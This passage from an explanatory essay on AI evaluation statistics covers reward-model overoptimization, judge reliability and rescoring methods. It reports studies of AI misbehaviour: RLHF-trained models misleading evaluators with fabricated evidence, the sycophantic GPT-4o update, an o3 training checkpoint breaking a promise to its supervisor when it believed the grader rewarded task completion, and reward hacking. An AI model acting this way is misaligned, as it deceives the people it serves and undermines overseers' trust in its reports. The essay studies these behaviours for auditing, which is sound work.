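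Their results also depend on what the auditor ranks. Within single benchmarks, their rankings of particular combinations of model and scaffold were very reliable (0.94 to 0.99), but reliability for the underlying models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. A composite score for a finished product may therefore be much more trustworthy than one for the model inside it.

Composites make the most sense when one underlying trait drives all the scores. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models and found support for a general ability plus a separate component for each benchmark. Model size was related much more consistently to the estimated general ability than to raw scores (reliability 0.97 against 0.53). This is good evidence for a carefully built composite of capability. Nobody has shown that safety has a similar common trait, and the opposite movements in Gringras's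 data give some reason to doubt it, though five models are too few to settle the question.

A reliable composite can still measure the wrong thing. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into the simulated judges. Their average had a G of 0.93 and agreed well with the simulated human ratings. Only a separate check for the effect of length revealed the preference. Similarly, if every benchmark in a safety composite is multiple choice, any distortion the format causes in all of them will make the composite look more reliable.

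An auditor can set a minimum score for each behavior and use the composite only to choose among models that meet every minimum. This keeps a good score on one behavior from offsetting a dangerous score on another. Gringras would drop the composite and publish a table of safety rates for every benchmark and scaffold. The table would also show how many requests it takes, on average, for a scaffold to produce one more unsafe answer than direct calls would. For the map-reduce scaffold, this number is 14 across all benchmarks, but 12 for social bias and 5 for misconceptions.

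## What happens when the summary score is also the training target?

Training a model to raise a composite score, unlike calculating the score in an audit, changes the outputs that the score summarizes. It may also change how well the score reflects what people wanted from the model. People often call this Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once someone aims for it. The most studied example in language models is the reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer.

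### How a reward model turns preferences into a number

To build a reward model, developers first ask people which of two answers they prefer, usually many thousands of times. The reward model gives every answer a score *r*, and its training adjusts the scores to fit

chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂),

where σ is the S-shaped function from the time-horizon formula. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an answer that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The score also omits the reasons for a preference. One person may choose an answer because it is correct and another because it is polite, and both choices raise the same number.

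Developers can use the score in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, a model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the developer repeatedly scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Both methods favor good answers, but they also favor answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose the score equals true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. If we measure everything from its average, then among answers with a given score,

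average true quality = score × *V*q / (*V*q + *V*e),

where *V*q is the variance of true quality and *V*e is the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 above average is only 2 better than average. Even so, a higher score still means a better answer. For true quality to fall, optimization has to reach answers on which the reward model is wrong in a more systematic way. If longer answers were better in all the comparisons that people made, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

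### A gold reward that rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because paying people to rate answers at every stage of optimization would be very expensive. The researchers treated the gold model's scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs. They then optimized language models against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

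They measured the amount of optimization by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is 0 if a model's outputs have the same distribution as before and grows as the two distributions move apart. For best-of-n sampling, it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = *d* × (α − β × *d*)

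reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (α − β × log *d*)

The original model has a gold score of 0. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means over-optimization sets in sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and the reinforcement learning curve at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails for very small *d*, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

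Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, and the proxy score is 1.2 × *d*.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

Both scores rise as the number of answers to select from increases to 148. With each further increase, the proxy score rises but the gold score falls, and with 60,000 answers the gold score is almost back to its level with four. Someone who had checked the proxy only on lightly optimized outputs would have found that the two scores always moved in the same direction.

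One of the paper's sample questions is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which is correct. Among 100, it was a confused answer about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score than the sponge. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. The gold model is therefore only a stand-in for human judgment, and Gao and colleagues note that their experiment can't capture how people's labels differ from what they really want.

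Larger proxies and more training data both reduced over-optimization, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Developers often try to limit it by penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point. In these experiments the penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

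Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and worked out how the number of comparisons matters. Suppose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, they prove that the average gain in true reward can't exceed

*s* × √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

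where *p* is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The *K* term explains the early rise that Gao and colleagues saw, which was roughly proportional to *d*. Once *K* is well above log(*pM*), moving further from the original model can't raise the limit and risks over-optimization. More data helps slowly, since 500 times as many comparisons raise log(*pM*) by only about 6.

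The experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the highest gold score that each proxy reached grew roughly as √(log *M*). For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted almost equally well, but growth proportional to *M* fitted badly. Aouad and colleagues found each peak from the gold scores, which a real developer doesn't have. They also cite work that found the same rise and fall when training on preferences without a separate reward model, and work in which combining several reward models reduced over-optimization. Combining them presumably helps for the same reason as averaging judges, and has the same weakness when they all share an error.

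### More approval without more correct answers

The gold model in these experiments was fixed, but human evaluators can become less accurate if training makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run.

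The table shows how reinforcement learning changed the evaluators' verdicts. A false positive is a wrong output that an evaluator accepts as correct. Wen and colleagues counted false positives only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
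| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Training lowered the evaluators' specificity, which alone can create an apparent improvement. If half of a model's answers are wrong both before and after training, a rise of 24 percentage points in the false positive rate adds 12 points to the approval rate.

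The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't careless. But the wrong programs had become harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. On the reading questions, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

The programming reward, which a program earned by passing the two simplest tests for its problem, had looked like a reasonable substitute for human judgment. It agreed with evaluators' verdicts almost as well as two evaluators agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more correct and misled evaluators far less often, so the flawed rewards are more likely to have caused the problem than reinforcement learning itself. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and the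 evaluators worked under tight time limits. Experts with more time might have caught many of the errors, but most of the user feedback developers collect is at least as hurried.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a similar problem in a product with hundreds of millions of users. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model much more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On April 27, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

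OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update before release. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, including on the tests of behavior. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it.

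Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. Several were concerned about changes in its tone and style, but none of the testing explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not include an evaluation for it. OpenAI had to weigh the update's good metrics against a few people's impressions. It chose to release the update and later called this the wrong decision.

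The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It published no figures or separate tests of each change, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. But because thumbs-up ratings were used in both the training and the A/B test, the test was a poor check on whether the model had learned to please people at their expense.

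Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality changes as reasons to block a release. It also committed to blocking releases based on qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests look good, and planned an optional early testing phase for some updates.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better model?

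Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model scores the answer labeled as better above the other. Measuring accuracy takes much less computation than training a language model with each candidate. But developers measure it before optimizing against the reward model, and usually on answers that other models wrote.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. The two models had nearly identical accuracy on three benchmarks.

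| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B, accuracy | RRM-32B, accuracy | Qwen3-14B, unsound reasons | RRM-32B, unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model in two separate runs, using rewards from Qwen3-14B in one and RRM-32B in the other. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general ability, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on the same tests.

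The last two columns offer a possible explanation. They give the share of correct choices for which the reward model's reasons didn't match a reference explanation. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but does so because the reply has bullet points. A model trained on such judgments could learn to write bullet points instead of being sympathetic. The comparison covers only two reward models, so it can't establish that this caused the collapse. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations and checked the reasons against them, so some reasons counted as "unsound" may be sound but different from Gemini's.

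In a larger study, benchmark scores were more closely linked to how well reward models chose answers than to how well they trained language models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. Reward models with higher benchmark scores chose better answers, with a correlation of 0.87. The researchers then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, where the scores mainly helped identify the worst ones. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models, as long as they suited the model being trained. Some of the highest-scoring ones didn't help at all, because their developers had built them from a different starting model than the one used for the language model.

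This difference makes sense because choosing among 16 answers gives a KL divergence of less than 2 and selects only answers the original model would write anyway, while reinforcement learning can move a model much further, toward answers unlike any in the benchmark.

Accuracy also does not measure how far apart the scores are. If a reward model ranks every answer correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the answers a language model is likely to write, training will be slow. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to *v*^(−1/3), where *v* is the variance of the reward model's scores over the language model's own answers. If *v* is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be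 less effective for training than a less accurate one that separates the answers more clearly, and the best reward model can differ from one language model to the next. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a proxy sometimes worked better than training on the true reward.

Among reasonably accurate reward models, then, the ranking by accuracy is poor evidence for which will train the best model by reinforcement learning.

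### Models that side with the grader

In all of these cases, a model can learn to exploit a flawed score without knowing that the score exists. A more capable model may also learn to work out what its grader (whatever scores its outputs) will reward, and aim for it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

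Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users' by changing what it believes those preferences are. They trained two copies of a model, each on its own set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. In one set, the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. If both copies write code in the style they believe the grader rewards, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognize that it was being tested.

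They applied this method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more at later stages over each of three other parties, which were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Its preferences among those three changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but results on the other two were mixed.

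A second experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The range from 9% to 87% contains the range from 24% to 40%, so the late model's beliefs about the grader had the larger effect on any scale that preserves the order of the rates. The gap was also much larger at the late stage in a test that pressured the model to falsify reports.

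To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's incomplete training. If the method is biased toward the grader, the absolute gaps for o3 may be too large, but a constant bias wouldn't explain why the gaps grew during training. Later models might have absorbed the documents better, but that should also have strengthened their preferences among the other parties.

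### Measures kept out of training

Two statistics that agree on ordinary outputs may stop agreeing once a developer has optimized a model for one of them. An auditor therefore needs to test the trained model with at least one measure that the developer didn't train on. Selecting by a score also optimizes for it, even when the model itself doesn't change, as in best-of-n sampling. A developer who tests twenty versions and releases the one with the lowest harm rate has partly selected for lucky or overly lenient scoring. The developer should estimate that version's rate again with new requests and, ideally, a different judge.

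A measure kept out of training can still mislead if it shares the target's weaknesses. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues took no part in the reinforcement learning, yet the trained models fooled them too. Checking answers against a reference key, running more thorough tests or giving experts more time would have been better. With a reward-seeking model, even an independent measure can mislead if the model recognizes what the auditor is grading. The late version of o3 would look fairly honest to an auditor who tested it only while it believed that honesty earned a reward.

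When developers train on a summary score, claims about what training changed are the most vulnerable, because the score can rise while the quality it is meant to measure stays level or falls. Trends across releases have the same problem if each new model has had more training on the score. Rankings are at risk mainly when developers have optimized one model harder than another. Claims that a behavior occurs at all are safer, since a transcript of a model breaking a promise is evidence of that behavior whatever the training rewarded. However, a low rate on a measure used in training is weak evidence that the behavior is rare.

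Optimizing a score can still improve a model. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score rose substantially before it fell. Malik and colleagues started from a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Their best reinforcement learning run raised that average above 60.3, the score of a comparable model that learned directly from preference data, without a separate reward model. They reported the best checkpoint from each run, which hides any later decline, but a developer can also select a good checkpoint by stopping training when an independent test stops improving.

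Developers can also train a new reward model on fresh comparisons as the language model changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, would add β × *d* × log *k* to the final gold score. They didn't test the assumption that α and β stay the same in every round, and the calculation can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Evaluators making fresh comparisons would still have the same blind spots, so this approach would not have fixed the problem Wen and colleagues found.

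## How can an auditor test whether a conclusion depends on the statistic?

An auditor who has saved every output can rescore them in a different way, usually for much less than a new audit. It helps to save each judge's scores and settings too, because a company may withdraw the judge model. The auditor can then change a cut-off or an average without judging the outputs again, though changing the judge or its prompt requires another round of judging.

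### Rescoring under every defensible choice

*IPMAN* (2026) describes *multiverse analysis* as testing one hypothesis under every data-processing and statistical choice that researchers consider justifiable. Each combination of choices is a specification, and a *specification curve* plots the results from lowest to highest, usually above a grid showing which choices produced each one. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), the grid covers the three kinds of choice that most often invalidated the published result.

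Suppose the travel agency wants to know whether a reminder of the approval rule reduces unauthorized actions. It runs its agent 400 times with the reminder and 400 times without, and two judges score every run from 1 to 10. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of runs at or above each cut-off.

| Judge | Cut-off | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −14 | −21 to −7 |
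| B | 5 | −11 | −18 to −4 |
| A | 7 | −8 | −14 to −2 |
| B | 7 | −5 | −11 to 1 |
| A | 9 | +1 | −3 to 5 |
| B | 9 | +3 | −1 to 7 |

Switching judges changes the result by only 2 or 3 points, but whether the reminder seems to help at all depends on the cut-off. The reminder probably prevents some of the milder violations, but there is no sign that it prevents the worst ones. Someone who saw only the third row would not know that.

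Four of the six specifications show a fall, but that doesn't make it two-thirds likely that the reminder works. All six use the same 800 runs, and the auditor chose which specifications to list. Adding cut-offs of 4 and 6 would probably make the count eight out of ten without any new runs. If both judges misread the approval rule, all the specifications could be wrong. *IPMAN* reports that methodologists tend to reject pooling the estimates and instead use the curve to see which choices matter, although it argues that the usual plots make this difficult.

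A metric that is defensible in general can be uninformative on a particular dataset. In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four models label 253 company answers to investors on a five-step scale from strong refusal to strong commitment, then scored the labels with five metrics. One metric accepted any label within one step of the right one, so a model that always gave the most common label would score 0.91. Another depended on the rarest category, which had two examples. They excluded both metrics under a rule whose thresholds they had fixed before ranking the models. Three ways of combining the remaining results then gave the same ranking, but with all five metrics they disagreed about the order of the two closest models. Without a rule fixed in advance, an auditor could drop whichever metrics contradict a preferred conclusion.

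Each specification that uses a judge model also needs to be run more than once, because hosted models can give different verdicts on identical inputs. Yorke (*Behind Aggregate Scores*, 2026) had GPT-4.1 compare answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 prompts, using eight versions of the judge's instructions. Rerunning the default version moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts. A version that put accuracy first differed from the default on 26.9% of prompts. Subtracting the average disagreement between reruns left 6.7 percentage points, so comparing single runs would have overstated the effect of the new instructions about fourfold.

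On Yorke's scale, 50 means the two models are equal. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 53.0 to 53.9 under the four versions of the instructions that had the judge reason first. It averaged 49.4 to 49.9 under the four that asked for only a verdict, mostly because the judge declared many more ties. The instructions therefore determined which model was nominally ahead, although the lower scores are close enough to 50 to call a tie. The individual verdicts were much less stable than the overall score. Only 26.4% of prompts had the same outcome in all 17 runs.

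The number of specifications grows quickly. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reanalyzed one social science study under 960 combinations of choices. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analyzed a single question about immigration and welfare, and 4,392 of their analyses passed a methodological review. An audit can take less work than these numbers suggest. Three judges with four prompts each require twelve rounds of judging, and the auditor can apply any number of cut-offs and averages to the scores from each round. But rescoring can't test choices made before the outputs existed, such as the scaffold or the wording of the requests.

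### Correcting a rate with human labels

A specification curve shows how much the judges differ, but not which of them is right. To find out, the auditor needs some human labels. Lee and colleagues turn the judge-error formula around to estimate the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge flags 18% of 2,000 outputs as harmful. People label another 200 outputs, drawn at random from the same audit, and find 20 harmful ones. The judge flags 18 of these 20 and 18 of the 180 harmless outputs. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, so the corrected rate is (0.18 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8, or 10%.

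*Prediction-powered inference* reaches the same answer without estimating either error rate. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, it takes the judge's rate on the large set and subtracts the judge's average error on the labeled set. Here the judge flagged 36 of the 200 labeled outputs and people flagged 20, an error of 8 percentage points, and 18% minus 8 points is 10%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge an adjustable weight:

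estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the labeled set).

Setting λ to 0 uses only the human labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. In this example, the sampling error is smallest when λ is about 0.44.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | 18% | ±1.7 |
| Inverted formula | 10% | ±5.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10% | ±4.6 |
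| Human labels alone | 10% | ±4.2 |
| PPI++ | 10% | ±3.3 |

The raw rate looks the most precise, but it is wrong. The inverted formula is less precise than the 200 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive when this happens. For a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, the formula beats human labels alone only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%, even with an unlimited number of judged outputs. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. For rare harms, an auditor with a good random sample of human labels should probably use PPI++ or the labels alone.

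The inverted formula is more useful when the labeled outputs come from a different source than the audited outputs. If half of the 200 labeled outputs had been harmful, the judge's misses and false alarms would have canceled in that sample, and prediction-powered inference would have left the 18% uncorrected. The inverted formula would still give 10%, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same on the labeled and audited outputs.

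Correcting two models with the same error rates can make the comparison between them worse. In the earlier example, the judge's raw rates were 18% and about 14% for models with true rates of 10% and 15%. Correcting each raw rate with the judge's error rates on that model recovers the true rates, but using the first model's error rates for both gives 10% and about 5%. The ranking is still wrong, and the gap is larger than in the raw rates. Fiedler found the same problem in simulations. When the judge's J was 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, a shared correction gave a worse comparison than the raw rates.

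All these methods treat the human label as the truth, and Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. Suppose one rater finds 10 of the 200 outputs harmful and another finds 30, because they disagree about whether general safety advice counts as help. The corrected rate is about 5% with the first rater's labels and 15% with the second's. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) acknowledges that a calibrated judge inherits the limitations of its human labels. When raters disagree because they define harm differently, the auditor can correct the rate under each definition and include both results in the specification curve.

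### How often do labeling errors change a conclusion?

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models repeat 37 labeling tasks from social science. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they checked whether the model's labels led to the same conclusion as human labels. An auditor who compares harm rates for two kinds of request does much the same calculation.

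With GPT-4o's labels, 26% of the comparisons that were not significant under human labels became significant. Of the differences that were significant under human labels, GPT-4o's labels missed 32% and reversed 4%. The overall error rate, weighting the two groups equally, was 31%. For the smallest models, the rate was about 50%, hardly better than the 53% for random labels. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, its size was off by about 40% on average. Reversals were fairly uncommon, so the direction of a significant effect was much more reliable than its size.

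The 31% may be too high for a current audit, because the models are now old and a result can count as wrong when its *p*-value moves only from 0.04 to 0.06. But it may also be too low, because Baumann and colleagues dropped texts on which the human annotators disagreed, and ambiguous cases are common in audits of conduct.

They tried several ways of using human labels to reduce these errors. Using 1,000 human labels alone lowered the overall error rate to about 20%. One correction method brought false positives down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 labels. But correction made the analysis miss real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without correction. A corrected result of "no significant effect" is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect.

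### Modeling ordinal scores and strict judges

Correcting a rate still requires a cut-off. An *ordinal logistic model* uses the whole scale without assuming that its steps are equal:

chance of a score of *k* or lower = σ(cut-point for *k* − shift).

The model estimates a cut-point for each score from the data. A condition that raises the shift multiplies the odds of exceeding every score by the same factor.

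In *Audit tools of the trade* (October 2026), Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues used this model to study how the context given to an automated auditor changes an audit. In their Petri audits, the auditor model received no extra context, a real codebase to draw on, or transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark. The study covered harmful compliance, sycophancy and reward hacking (here, using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks). They ran about 20 audits for each combination. The table gives average reward-hacking scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

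| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Across the four pairs, the codebase multiplied the odds of a higher score by 0.28, and the transcripts multiplied them by about 25 (95% interval 12 to 49). With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, scores were already so low that the codebase could not reduce them much. Neither resource had a consistent effect on harmful compliance or sycophancy.

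The transcripts themselves may not have mattered much. Giving the auditor only the abstract of the benchmark paper produced most of the increase, perhaps because it described the kind of behavior to look for. Slater and colleagues then tried another team's scenarios for reward hacking. A library of codebases still lowered the scores in three of the four pairs, but the transcripts no longer raised them. The levels in such an audit therefore depend as much on the auditor's instructions as on the target.

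The ranking of models could change too. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor and no extra material, DeepSeek scored higher than Grok for sycophancy, by 5.7 to 3.4. With the codebase, Grok scored higher, by 5.0 to 4.1, although those two intervals overlap. With Grok as the auditor, DeepSeek scored much higher in both conditions.

The researchers also used the other team's yes-or-no grader to rescore the audits that used that team's scenarios. Reward hacking appeared lower with the codebases and higher with the transcripts, but neither effect was statistically significant. Slater and colleagues think this is because a yes-or-no scale is less sensitive. That is plausible because, with 20 audits per group, the 95% interval for the change includes zero even if cases fall from 8 to 3. But the two graders also used different instructions, so the scale may not be the only cause.

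An ordinal model can also mislead, because it applies one multiplier at every cut-off and so its fitted curves can never cross. In the refund example, the reminder lowered the rate at a cut-off of 5 and may have raised it at 9. A single multiplier would describe neither change, so the auditor should compare the fitted model with the actual rate at each cut-off.

Slater and colleagues averaged the three judges' scores before fitting their model, which treats the steps between scores as equal. A Rasch model avoids this averaging by giving each judge its own severity. Generalizability theory also separates sources of variation, but it normally uses the raw scores and so treats the steps as equal too.

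*Rating the Raters*, from August 2026, applied Rasch models to nine language models' ratings of hate speech in social media comments. The questions ranged from a comment's sentiment to whether it called for genocide. Researchers had already built a scale for these questions from the ratings of more than 11,000 people. All nine language models flagged hateful features more readily than the median person did. A scale built only from the language models' ratings put the comments in much the same order as the human scale (Spearman correlation 0.92), but it spaced the most severe questions much further apart. The language models therefore matched people much better on the ranking of comments than on how hateful they rated them.

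The study also found that the thresholds between neighboring answers were out of order on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, which suggests that the models were not using the five options as a steady progression. Measuring agreement would not reveal this problem, since the models' agreement on the violence question was still fairly high (0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). An auditor who finds disordered thresholds can merge neighboring answers and refit the statistical model.

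A single severity for each judge can still be too simple. All nine models were more likely to flag comments aimed at Muslims than their overall severity predicted, and most were less likely to flag comments aimed at gay people. An auditor comparing groups would need to add terms for these differences, or the correction could create a false gap. *Rating the Raters* also acknowledges that designing and validating the questions takes considerable work, and it tested the method only on comments written by people. In an audit with one question and one judge, a Rasch model can't separate the judge's strictness from the audited model's behavior.

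### Comparing outputs without a score

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same source, without first labeling them. Suppose an auditor asks a hosted model the same 50 questions in March and June, 20 times each. One common measure of distance is

average similarity within March + average similarity within June − 2 × average similarity between March and June.

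If these similarities are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, the distance is 0.12. The auditor then shuffles the dates among answers to the same question 1,000 times and recalculates the distance each time. If only 20 shuffles give a distance of 0.12 or more, the *p*-value is about 0.02, and the model has probably changed. The same test can show whether a hosted judge has changed between two audits.

Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, compared many models at once. They used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, averaged the lists over repeated answers to each question, and measured the distance between each pair of models' averages. They then used these distances to draw a map on which similar models lie close together.

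In one study, researchers fine-tuned 50 versions of a Llama 2 model and included posts about politics and government in the fine-tuning data for half of them. Ten questions on that topic distinguished the two groups about as well as fifty questions on unrelated topics. An auditor who finds no difference between two models may therefore have missed one by asking about the wrong subject.

Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, calculate how close such a map is to the one that unlimited answers would produce. Their guarantee that the error vanishes as the collection of models grows requires the number of answers per question to grow faster than the square of the number of models. It also assumes that the answers' variability is bounded and that the averaged embeddings have no heavy tails. These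 conditions are sufficient, but an audit may need fewer answers in practice, since Helm and colleagues got useful maps from one answer per question. Even a map with no sampling error would describe the models only on the chosen questions and under the chosen embedding.

Choosing an embedding also means choosing a statistic. An embedding that mostly captures the topic might place a bomb recipe close to a refusal to provide it. Helm and colleagues note that averaging the embeddings also discards information. If one model always gives a moderate answer and another alternates between two extremes, their average embeddings can be identical.

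Detecting a difference between models doesn't show that the difference matters. With enough outputs, a test can reliably distinguish two models that differ only in British and American spelling, yet miss a dangerous answer that appears once in 10,000 outputs. These tests are useful for deciding which outputs to read, but they can't determine which model is safer or how often either one misbehaves.

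### Choosing the statistic in advance

An auditor who can rescore the same outputs in hundreds of ways can also publish only the most convenient result. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) warns of this because AI analysts can quickly produce many defensible analyses with different conclusions. Baumann and colleagues found that for 94% of hypotheses with no significant difference under human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction. Each task had at least 90 combinations, so these figures describe the worst result among many attempts, not the risk from one honest choice.

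An auditor can prevent this kind of selection by registering the judge, prompt, cut-off and main comparison before seeing the results, and then reporting everything registered. Registration also makes a *p*-value easier to interpret, because readers know how many comparisons the auditor planned.

Registration does not correct a judge's errors. The 31% error rate for GPT-4o is an average over prompts, without selecting favorable results, so registering one of those prompts would not have lowered it. CoMPASS fixed its tests in advance, yet changing the judge still reversed some of its treatment effects. *On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* (2026) adds that results can remain unstable under registered protocols because researchers still make choices that the protocol leaves implicit. A registered test may also be too weak to detect a disparity, which an auditor can check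 by planting one of known size.

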